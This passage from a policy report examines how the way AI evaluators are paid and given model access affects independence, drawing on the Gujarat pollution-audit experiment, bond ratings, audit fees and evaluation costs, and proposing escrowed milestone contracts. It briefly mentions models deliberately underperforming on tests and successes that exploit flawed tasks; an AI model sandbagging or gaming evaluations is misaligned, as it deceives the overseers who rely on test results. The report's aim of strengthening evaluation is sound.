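None of the American measures described in the previous section sets up a common fund, and Anthropic has hired Accenture directly.

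## Does the source of payment change what auditors find?

The closest thing to a direct test of a pooled fund is a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose, paid and checked the auditors of several hundred factories. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. Research on bond ratings and company accounts has found more mixed results.

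### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme has required Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor then sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

The scheme's rules were strict. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Defenders of developer funding want to put similar rules in contracts. But the scheme's regulator barely checked the auditors' work. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

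The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
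- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called backchecks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

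Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors of these factories had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7 per cent of factories above the limit, while the backchecks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

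Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firms reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of the new system's particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the backchecks.

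The factories responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system than in those under the old one (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings). The reduction came mostly from water pollution and the dirtiest factories. The regulator usually threatened to close a factory or cut its power only for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to change. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

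### Separating the payer from the rest of the package

The experiment could not show how much of the 80 per cent came from changing the payer. The sample was too small to test each change in a separate group of factories, so the researchers introduced the first three together and added pay for accuracy in the second year.

The changes also depended on one another. If a factory could still choose its auditor, a central pool would pay the lenient firm the factory had picked. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Higher fees alone might have done nothing, because an auditor could skip the measurements and keep the extra money. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work cost an average auditor about $520 more than skipping it, while the pay rise was only about $420.

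Two findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered in their own right, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old one, just as accuracy pay began. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at factories under the old system after one of those factories was backchecked, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

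AI evaluations could use backchecks and accuracy pay without a pooled fund. A developer could pay an evaluator directly while an outside body repeated some of the tests. In Gujarat, the whole package worked much better than letting companies hire auditors whom nobody checked, but that result doesn't show how a pooled fund would compare with company payment under strict checks.

A laboratory experiment comes closer to separating the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying the auditor. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* varied whether a supplier chose the auditor, paid the auditor, or did both, and reports that auditors were more lenient when the supplier did both. Participants have much less at stake than a firm that depends on audit fees, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over to real audits.

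Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of factories' compliance with codes of conduct for suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did, and fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014) cites similar findings in support of rotating auditors and not letting companies pay their own. But suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a supplier may have fixed its problems after the team's first visit. Random assignment ruled out explanations of this kind in Gujarat.

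### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

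*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's on bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's rated the same bond higher than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to cut borrowing costs by about 0.1 percentage points.

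S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This is the pattern we would expect if S&P was pleasing its best customers, and a general change in its methods would not easily explain it.

However, higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better and faster at predicting defaults. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher profits later. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency private information that an agency paid by investors doesn't get.

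The two studies are compatible. An agency could learn more about its clients and still favour the most valuable ones, and the first effect could outweigh the second. The companies with the most to gain from a better rating may also have had the most useful information to share, which would weaken the inference that S&P was favouring them.

AI developers also hold private information that evaluators need, so a close commercial relationship could improve an evaluator's findings as well as bias them. But a developer can give an evaluator access to its systems without paying it, as four developers did for METR.

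### Audit fees and company accounts

Companies nearly always pay their own financial auditors, so researchers usually compare auditors who earn a lot from a client with those who earn less, rather than comparing sources of payment. They often measure an auditor's toughness by whether it issues a "going-concern" opinion, a formal warning that the client may not survive. An auditor who wants to keep a client happy has a reason not to issue one.

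Several of these studies find no effect. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no link between such warnings and a client's audit fees, its fees for other services such as consulting, or the total. One explanation is that American auditors fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than losing a client.

*Auditor independence in a private firm and low litigation risk setting* (Hope and Langli, 2007) tested that explanation in Norway, where auditors faced little legal risk. Norwegian courts heard only 40 cases against auditors between 1945 and 2005. The study also used private companies, which get less public attention than listed ones. It still found no evidence that auditors with higher fees gave fewer warnings, using up to 433,000 yearly observations of companies. Hope and Langli suggest that professional ethics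 and the long-term value of a reputation for integrity may explain this.

Other results are less reassuring. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors who earned more from non-audit services were less likely to warn about distressed clients. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, found a similar pattern around 2002, when the United States tightened its audit law, followed by trends that suggest better audits. Kao, Li and Zhang, in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity*, found that auditors' dependence on a client's fees had little connection with whether they issued warnings from 2004 to 2011. Public scrutiny and stricter law may have weakened the effect of fees, though many other things changed in those years.

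The studies that found no effect may have missed one. Going-concern opinions are a crude measure, as *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes, because an auditor can be lenient in many ways that never affect the final opinion. A large fee may also pay for more thorough work, which would offset any bias. Most importantly, comparing large fees with small ones can't show what would happen if someone other than the client paid. If every auditor slightly favours the client regardless of the fee, these studies will find no difference.

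Enron is the usual example of fees corrupting an audit. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. The case illustrates the incentive but doesn't prove that the fees caused the audit to fail. People remember Enron because it collapsed, but many audit firms earned similar fees from clients that didn't.

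The fees Enron paid were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a 15 per cent cap on income from one client would not have limited them. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than Andersen as a whole did, much as Faculty could come to depend on Anthropic.

### Korea's appointed auditors

Researchers can study the choice of auditor separately from the payment in South Korea, where the regulator designates some companies' auditors. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) used this practice in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* and noted that there was little research on clients' power to hire and fire auditors. Since 2019, after an accounting fraud at the shipbuilder Daewoo, a company covered by the rules may choose its auditor for six years and must then accept the regulator's choice for three.

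Kim and Kim found that companies with a designated auditor had better financial reporting, partly because they did less "smoothing", or shifting profits between years to make them look steady. The companies evidently still pay for their audits, since they have complained about the cost. According to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*, the average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won in 2021, and audits took longer.

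Korea's experience gives some support to the idea that companies can keep paying their auditors if someone else chooses them. But the extra audit hours may have improved the accounts more than the appointment did. An AI developer assigned an evaluator might also pay more, because it could no longer switch to another.

### Four ways the payer can affect a finding

A developer can get lenient findings without influencing any evaluator, by choosing one who is already lenient. Suppose one evaluator considers a safeguard inadequate if it fails in 2 per cent of attempts, while another accepts a failure rate of up to 5 per cent. If the safeguard fails in 3 per cent, the developer can hire the second evaluator and truthfully report that an outside expert approved it. Both evaluators would have reached the same findings whoever paid them. This works just as well under a fixed fee, and also with unpaid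 evaluators if the developer decides which of them get access.

The hope of being hired again affects an evaluator that already has the job. A fixed fee such as OpenAI's does not remove that hope, and an evaluator that refuses fees but depends on short-term grants may instead hope that its donor will renew them.

Evaluators can also be biased unconsciously, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and this bias may grow when they spend weeks working beside the client's staff. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors can't remain impartial once they are closely involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of the problem. But many of the auditors there were fabricating data, which an auditor can choose to stop as soon as it no longer pays, while an evaluator who is unaware of a bias can't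 make that choice.

Evaluators can fear losing future access whether or not developers pay them, as METR's experience shows. Having a fund choose the evaluator would not remove that fear unless developers had to give access to whomever the fund chose.

| Mechanism | Developer chooses and pays a fixed fee | No fee, but the developer controls access | Outside body chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
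| Selection of lenient evaluators | Remains | Remains, through decisions on whom to admit | Mostly removed, unless developers have a veto |
| Hope of renewal | Remains | Shifts to the donor | Shifts to the outside body |
| Unconscious bias | Remains | Remains where staff work closely together | Remains where staff work closely together |
| Loss of future access | Remains | Remains | Remains without a right of access |

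### A scale from 0 to 3

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead proposes a scale of independence for audits of AI agents. A review by the agent itself or its operators scores 0. A review by a second team in the same organisation and reporting line scores 1, and a review by a separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays scores 2. A review scores 3 only if a third party, such as a regulator or an insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable access.

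Accenture's work for Anthropic would score 2. METR doesn't fit neatly anywhere on the scale. It is more independent than a 2 because the companies it assesses don't pay it, but it lacks the enforceable access required for a 3.

The full protocol also grades how much the auditor relies on the same AI components as the audited system, and whether the company could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three scores becomes the overall grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 0 overall if it used the developer's model to check the developer's account of events. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of 2 on the payment scale for high-risk systems and 3 for safety-critical ones.

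Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults audits of each grade would catch, but they build the effect of payment into the calculation. They assume that an outside firm paid by the company reports 90 per cent of the faults it finds, and that a firm appointed by a third party reports all of them. They say they chose such figures rather than measuring them, so the calculation is not evidence that payment matters.

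### From factories to frontier AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of factories, so the researchers could assign auditors at random without much loss of skill. In AI, only a handful of organisations can test an unreleased model for biological risks. Frontier developers are also few, so each one makes up a much larger share of an evaluator's possible business than any factory did for a Gujarat auditor. The pressure to please a client could therefore be stronger in AI. But misconduct is also easier to notice in a small field. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may matter more in concentrated markets, but point out that it did not keep American auditors and rating agencies reliable.

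Learning a new AI client's systems also takes longer than measuring a factory's waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year for auditors who have to learn a lot about each client. That would suit evaluators who work inside a developer, but it would also give them more time to become friends with its staff.

The lack of settled standards is a bigger obstacle to copying Gujarat. The legal limit for airborne particles there was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a backchecker could repeat the measurement with the same instrument. No comparable limit exists for a model's ability to deceive people. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 roughly halved when its reviewers changed which successes counted. Two honest teams could disagree by that much, so a backcheck that differed from the original finding would not by itself show bias. Unconscious bias can also affect findings more when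 standards are vague, because an evaluator can favour a client without writing anything false.

AI evaluators also differ from Gujarat's auditors in their access. Gujarat's factories faced closure if they didn't submit an audit, although roughly 30 per cent in each group still didn't submit one in a given year. Most AI evaluators work by invitation. If a frontier developer could refuse any evaluator that a fund assigned to it, it would be most likely to refuse the harshest ones, and the fund's published findings would be too favourable.

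Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst polluters. If AI developers faced no penalty for ignoring evaluators' reports, better funding might make those reports more accurate without making any model safer.

The same incentive exists in AI evaluation, because an evaluator can lose work by displeasing the company that hires it. This pressure affected auditors in very different industries, so it probably affects AI evaluators too. But AI evaluators are not known to fabricate results as Gujarat's auditors did, so an 80 per cent reduction in false reports is a poor forecast of what a pooled fund would achieve.

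### An experiment for AI evaluators

No published study appears to compare the findings of developer-paid AI evaluators with those of independently paid ones. Comparing existing reports wouldn't settle the question, because METR and a developer-paid evaluator may test different abilities, on different models, with different amounts of time. Developers may also give their hardest problems to the evaluators they trust most.

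A better study would vary choice and payment separately. A fund and several developers could agree on a list of safety claims, such as "this safeguard blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with a weapon", and assign each claim at random to one of four arrangements:

| | Developer pays | Fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the evaluator | Current commercial practice | Outside money without outside choice |
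| Fund chooses the evaluator | Similar to Korea's appointed auditors | Similar to Gujarat's new system |

The fee, time, access and computing budget would be the same in all four arrangements. Each evaluator would work under several of them, as Gujarat's audit firms did, so that an unusually harsh team didn't distort the results for one arrangement. Where the developer chose the evaluator, it would have to be free to choose a different one next time. Otherwise the evaluators would have no renewal to worry about.

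Evaluators would submit their conclusions to a trustee before the developer saw a draft. A second team would then repeat a sample of the tests without knowing who had chosen or paid the first. The main result would be the rate of false reassurance, the share of claims that an evaluator approved but the second team found to be wrong. The study should also count false alarms, since a fund could make evaluators too harsh.

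A study would need about 35 backchecked claims in each of the two groups it compared to detect a fall in false reassurance from 29 to 5 per cent, roughly the change in Gujarat, and about 350 in each to detect a fall from 29 to 20 per cent. These estimates assume the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The true requirement would be higher because claims about the same model tend to be right or wrong together. With so few frontier models released each year, a study could easily miss a moderate effect.

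Planting faults would reduce disagreement over what counts as a correct finding. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A developer could likewise weaken a safeguard in a test copy of a model and tell only the trustee. An evaluator who missed the fault or played it down would be wrong by any standard.

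Developers would have to volunteer to take part, and those that did might be the least inclined to pressure their evaluators. The four arrangements also would not remove evaluators' fear of losing access, because every evaluator would want to be invited back. To measure the effect of that fear, the developers could guarantee a randomly chosen half of the evaluators access to their next three models, regardless of what those evaluators reported.

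## Are free compute and model access a form of payment?

Some evaluators refuse a developer's cash but accept free use of its models, which can be worth a great deal. In March 2026, someone stole one of METR's access keys for public models and in three weeks used up about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free (METR, 2026).

One argument for treating free tokens differently from cash is that a developer should pay for testing its own model. If evaluators had to buy the tokens, donors' money would become revenue for the company being tested. Evaluators also can't use tokens to pay salaries.

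The opposing argument is that an evaluator comes to depend on a benefit the developer can withdraw. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but a company's credits as only partly under its control, because the company can take them back. Barnes, METR's founder, accepts some of this criticism, having listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives.

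### Four kinds of free access

Permission to test an unreleased model is the one benefit that cash can't replace, because only the developer has the model. It isn't payment in the ordinary sense, because the evaluator can't use it for anything else, but it gives the developer more power over the evaluator than a modest fee would.

Free use of a model for one evaluation is easier to replace, because the developer could bill for it at public prices and a donor could pay. The evaluator uses up the tokens during the test, much as a financial auditor uses a desk and a login at a client's office only for the audit. If the developer gives only what the test needs, the free access is closer to a cost of the test than to income for the evaluator.

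Continuing free use for general research is much more like a donation. Barnes wrote that several developers gave METR free access even when it wasn't running a specific evaluation. METR could buy the same use of public models, so the free tokens save it money it would otherwise have to raise. The $600,000 figure covers only the thief's use, so METR's own use may be lower or higher. But METR was slow to notice the theft partly because its normal work also uses large volumes of tokens.

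Hardware credits pay for time on rented chips, which an evaluator can use to run open-weight models. Many companies rent out chips, so cash can replace these credits fairly easily. The conflict of interest is small unless the cloud company also develops the model under test, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft sometimes do.

Several sources of free tokens protect an evaluator less than several sources of cash would. If Anthropic stopped giving an evaluator tokens, the evaluator couldn't use OpenAI's tokens to finish a study of Claude.

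### Three definitions of payment

METR's rule against compensation doesn't cover free tokens. METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. The mention of engineering suggests that METR's staff also use free models for everyday work such as writing software, an ordinary running cost for a research organisation.

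OpenAI's broader definition of compensation includes API credits, which pay for use of a model through its programming interface. An assessor that accepts only credits therefore counts as paid under OpenAI's definition but not under METR's.

AVERI lists its offers of credits next to its donors. In his announcement, Brundage says the offers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab, but not how much each company offered or whether AVERI accepted. This matters less for AVERI than it would for METR, because AVERI needs fewer tokens.

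### Researcher-access programmes

Researchers without such relationships can apply for credits through developers' public programmes, but the amounts are small.

| | OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and non-profits that do research | Researchers on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority |
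| Usual amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, with more in rare cases |
| Expiry | After 12 months, with no extension or renewal | No date in the published terms |
| Models | Public models only | Standard public models only |
| Decisions | Every three months | Every month |

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* favours early-stage researchers with little money, and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* sets out who is eligible. Anthropic sometimes gets thousands of applications to its own programme in a week. Its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says that it may reject any of them without giving a reason. A researcher who criticised Anthropic and was then refused credits without explanation would not know whether the criticism had played a part.

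Both companies also apply their normal usage rules to people in these programmes. This is awkward for red-teaming, because a tester trying to get dangerous answers from a model looks much like a customer who wants them. Anthropic acts against accounts whose prompts break its rules too often, including researchers' accounts. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, so testers with contacts inside the company may have the most freedom.

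In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger programme that will give 100,000 academic researchers free use of its most advanced models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Each researcher can invite four collaborators. OpenAI presents the programme as help for scientists and mathematicians. A ChatGPT account is a poor substitute for API credits when an evaluator needs to run thousands of automated tests.

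Adan and colleagues examined the terms of similar programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle in December 2025 and found none that offered long-term access with automatic renewal. One project they studied, a set of language tests called IrokoBench, had to combine five short-term sources of money and computing. An evaluator in that position can finish one study but can't promise to repeat it on the next model.

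### What evaluations cost to run

Evaluators can run simple tests for $1,000, but tests of agents often cost far more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. That paid for 21,730 attempts, at an average of $1.84 each.

Costs vary widely around the average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running one agent through GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. A full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, cost about $9,500. Higher spending didn't always produce better scores. On a web browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 succeeded 40 per cent of the time, while one that cost $171 succeeded 42 per cent of the time.

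Repeating tests multiplies these costs. Eight runs of the whole leaderboard would have cost about $320,000. Evaluators have good reason to repeat tests, because an agent that succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks in one run may succeed on only 25 per cent in every one of eight runs.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed constant or risen, even though the price of a given level of performance had fallen sharply. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the typical cost of a single pass through software-engineering benchmarks at a few hundred dollars, but a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

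Government evaluators work on a larger scale. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes UK AISI tests of six models on five benchmarks. The models attempted each task five times under each of two sets of conditions, with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt had reached its limit, the models would have used about 329 billion tokens, which would have cost nearly $1 million at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens. The actual total was lower because an attempt could end early when the model solved the task.

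### How a smaller grant changes the result

The cost of a test is the number of tasks, times the attempts at each task, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks and four attempts at each. If each attempt uses 10 million tokens and the price is $3 per million, the test costs:

100 × 4 × 10 × $3 = $12,000

The cost of a test depends heavily on the model's price. The Hugging Face article gives input prices of $15 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both older models. At those prices, the same test would cost $60,000 on Claude Opus 4.1 and $400 on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

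If the developer halves the grant to $6,000, the evaluator has to cut something. The effect on the margin of error depends on what it cuts. With *T* tasks and *A* attempts at each, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average success rate is roughly:

1.96 × √(*v*/*T* + *w*/(*T* × *A*))

*v* measures how much the success rate varies from task to task, and *w* measures how much luck affects each attempt. If the model succeeds half the time on average, and its success rates across tasks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, then *v* is 0.09 and *w* is 0.16.

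| Use of the credits | Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 100 | 4 | 10 million | $12,000 | ±7.1 points |
| Half the attempts | 100 | 2 | 10 million | $6,000 | ±8.1 points |
| Half the tasks | 50 | 4 | 10 million | $6,000 | ±10.0 points |
| Half the tokens per attempt | 100 | 4 | 5 million | $6,000 | About ±7 points, but the score may be too low |

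Running fewer attempts per task does the least damage, because a second attempt at the same task gives the evaluator less information than an attempt at a new one. With only 50 tasks, a measured success rate of 50 per cent would be consistent with a true rate from 40 to 60 per cent. A $1,000 researcher grant would pay for one attempt at each of 33 tasks, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

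Shortening each attempt is the most dangerous way to save compute, because the margin of error hardly changes and the result looks as precise as before. But a test with a small budget can miss what a model can do, as happened in UK AISI's hacking test. McFadyen and colleagues found that this problem can grow as models improve. An evaluator whose credits stay the same each year could therefore make each new model look safer than it is.

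### Computing paid for by donors and governments

A donor can pay for computing instead, as Coefficient Giving did in July 2026 with a $600,000 grant to Epoch AI, enough for 50 tests like the $12,000 example. Epoch AI can use the grant to test a model without asking the model's developer for a favour, though it still does paid work for several developers.

The drawback of a donor's compute grant is that some of the money is likely to go to the developers. If Epoch AI spent the whole $600,000 on tokens from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a charity would in effect have paid those companies for tokens they could easily have provided for free. This is the best argument for accepting free tokens, at least for a specific test.

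Adan and colleagues offer some evidence from 12 African evaluation projects on how the source of computing relates to independence. They rated independence as high for Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that tested speech recognition on chips paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. They rated it as partial for Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, whose team used free OpenAI credits to test OpenAI's models and included several people who worked for OpenAI. These ratings partly follow from the paper's definition of independence, which includes control over resources. They don't show that free credits changed anyone's findings.

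Governments also provide compute directly. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on public machines, along with resources donated by companies. Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

Public machines are most useful for testing open-weight models. They can't run the leading closed models, because the developers keep those on their own systems. A public programme could buy tokens for researchers, but if it relies on donated tokens, researchers still depend on the developers' generosity.

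### Putting a value on credits

An evaluator can show how much it depends on free credits by recording them as income. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, does something similar. Its *Financial Transparency* page lists compute credits separately from cash and estimates their value at $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026. It gives no value for a 2025 gift from Thinking Machines. The Google credits were worth about 0.5 per cent of the roughly $21 million in cash donations listed for 2025, so MATS could easily do without them.

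The same sum could matter far more to an organisation that runs expensive tests. Suppose an evaluator gets $8 million from donors and tokens worth $2 million from one developer. Its cash accounts would show no dependence on the developer, but if it counted the tokens, the developer would supply 20 per cent of its income, which would exceed a 15 per cent cap.

Public prices are the best basis for estimating the value of free access, since the evaluator would have to pay them if the developer stopped providing it. They may overstate the loss, because the evaluator would probably use fewer tokens if it had to pay. Providing the access costs the developer even less.

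Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. A large gift of tokens would seem to count as a potential conflict. A full disclosure can be short. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of 11 enterprise AI systems by employees of the software company Iterate.ai, gives the total cost of running the models ($245.99) and states that no supplier provided credits, discounts, free use or early access.

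Few papers are open about their compute costs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a review of well-known agent benchmarks which found that their papers disclosed almost nothing about the cost of running the models. Without those figures, readers can't work out how large a gift of compute or model access the researchers would have needed, or whether they cut the test short to save money.

### Terms that limit a developer's power

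A developer can guarantee an evaluator a fixed quota for a fixed period. A quota in tokens is safer than one in dollars, because a $12,000 grant buys only half the planned test if the next model costs twice as much to use. The quota also needs an upper limit. METR's free key had none, which let the thief use so much, and METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

Rate limits, which restrict how many tokens an evaluator can use per minute, can make a generous quota useless. The example test needs 4 billion tokens. To finish in two weeks, the evaluator has to use about 200,000 tokens a minute around the clock. At 50,000 a minute, the test would take nearly eight weeks, and the developer might have released the model by then. The agreement should therefore set a minimum rate as well as a total number of tokens.

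Evaluators also need control over what the developer stores. If a developer keeps the prompts and answers from a private test, it could train a later model on them or learn the results before the evaluator has written its report. OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed", which means it doesn't keep this data. The evaluator should be able to decide when that is needed, since it knows which of its tests must stay secret.

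The most important term is that the developer can't take credits back because of a bad finding. It could still suspend a stolen key or an account used for a real attack, but an arbitrator could review the decision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, partly so that the developer can't restrict access when the evaluator finds something worrying. The same protection should cover the tokens needed to follow up on that finding. There appears to be no public record of a developer withdrawing credits over a bad report, but evaluators can still worry about it.

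A neutral buyer could remove much of that worry. The pooled fund proposed in Tech Policy Press, for example, could buy tokens at public prices and distribute them to evaluators. Developers would still pay, but none could cut off a particular evaluator's credits. The fund could also negotiate bulk discounts and reserve some tokens for urgent tests.

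## Can payment be tied to verified work without buying a result?

A contract can make an evaluator's fee depend on whether it did the agreed work rather than on what it found. But whoever judges whether the work was good enough also decides whether the evaluator gets paid.

### What a payment can reward

A client can pay for a favourable conclusion, for delivery, for accuracy or for finding a fault.

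| The client pays for | What this encourages | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| A favourable conclusion | Approval | The evaluator overlooks problems or sets an easy test |
| Delivery | Finishing the agreed work on time | The evaluator does the minimum, or the client calls an unwelcome report incomplete |
| Accuracy | Careful measurement | The evaluator copies whatever method it expects the checker to use |
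| Finding a fault | A determined search for problems | The evaluator exaggerates a fault or reports one fault as several |

A fee for a favourable conclusion is a contingent fee, which AEF-1 forbids. A contract can contain one without mentioning conclusions. Suppose a developer offers its evaluator a $50,000 bonus if the model launches on schedule. A serious finding would delay the launch, so the evaluator earns more by not making one. A ban on contingent fees should therefore also cover payments tied to the developer's release date.

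Paying for accuracy was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, but AI test results depend partly on chance. If a model succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts and two honest teams each make 100 attempts, their results will differ by about 14 percentage points or more roughly one time in twenty. An accuracy bonus that required closer agreement than that would often reward or punish evaluators for luck.

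An evaluator paid by the fault earns nothing if it searches for a month and finds none, even though a well-documented search that found nothing is useful evidence. Payment on delivery is therefore the safest basis for most contracts, provided that someone checks what the evaluator delivers.

### A milestone contract, step by step

A milestone contract pays for delivery in stages. The payer first puts the whole fee in escrow, an account run by a neutral third party such as a law firm. The work then goes through six steps:

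1. **Agreed protocol.** The evaluator and the developer agree which claims to test, with which tasks, how many attempts and what scoring rules. The escrow agent keeps a dated copy.
2. **Access confirmed.** The evaluator runs a short trial to make sure it has the right version of the model, working tools and enough tokens.
3. **Runs logged.** The evaluator carries out the tests and records every attempt, including those that failed or that it abandoned.
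4. **Report delivered.** The developer and the escrow agent receive the report on the same day.
5. **Check by a second party.** Another organisation examines the logs and repeats a sample of the work.
6. **Release of funds.** The escrow agent pays the last instalment if the evaluator followed the protocol, whatever it found.

Fixing the protocol in advance is a form of pre-registration, a practice from medical research in which scientists record their plan before they see any results. It stops either side from dropping tests that came out badly. The protocol can also specify whether to count successes that exploit flaws in the tests, like those METR found with GPT-5.4, so that nobody can make that choice after seeing how it changes the score.

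No protocol can anticipate everything, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as issues emerge. An evaluator can do this openly by recording the date and reason for each change and reporting planned and unplanned tests separately.

SecureBio holds back some tasks to catch models trained on the rest. It also puts "canary strings" in its evaluations, which are distinctive sequences of characters that make leaked copies easier to find. An evaluator can deposit its held-back tasks with the escrow agent before testing starts, so that it can later prove it didn't swap in easier or harder ones.

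OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations lists much of what a log and report should contain, including the model's settings, tools and safeguards, the number of attempts, the tokens and time used, and the cost. The list also covers how the evaluators looked for problems that distort scores, such as refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance by the model. A contract could make these items its conditions for accepting a report, since none of them depends on whether the model did well.

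The developer's usage records are a useful check on the evaluator's logs. If the evaluator logs 300 attempts but used enough tokens for 450, it has to explain the other 150.

A backcheck can cover just a sample of the runs. If an evaluator scored 15 of its 300 runs wrongly, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of the errors about 94 per cent of the time. If it scored only three wrongly, the chance would fall to 42 per cent. Rereading logs is cheap, but it can't reveal that an evaluator used a poor set of tools, so the checker should also rerun some tests. The developer therefore has to keep the tested version of the model available until the check is over.

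### Who should check the work

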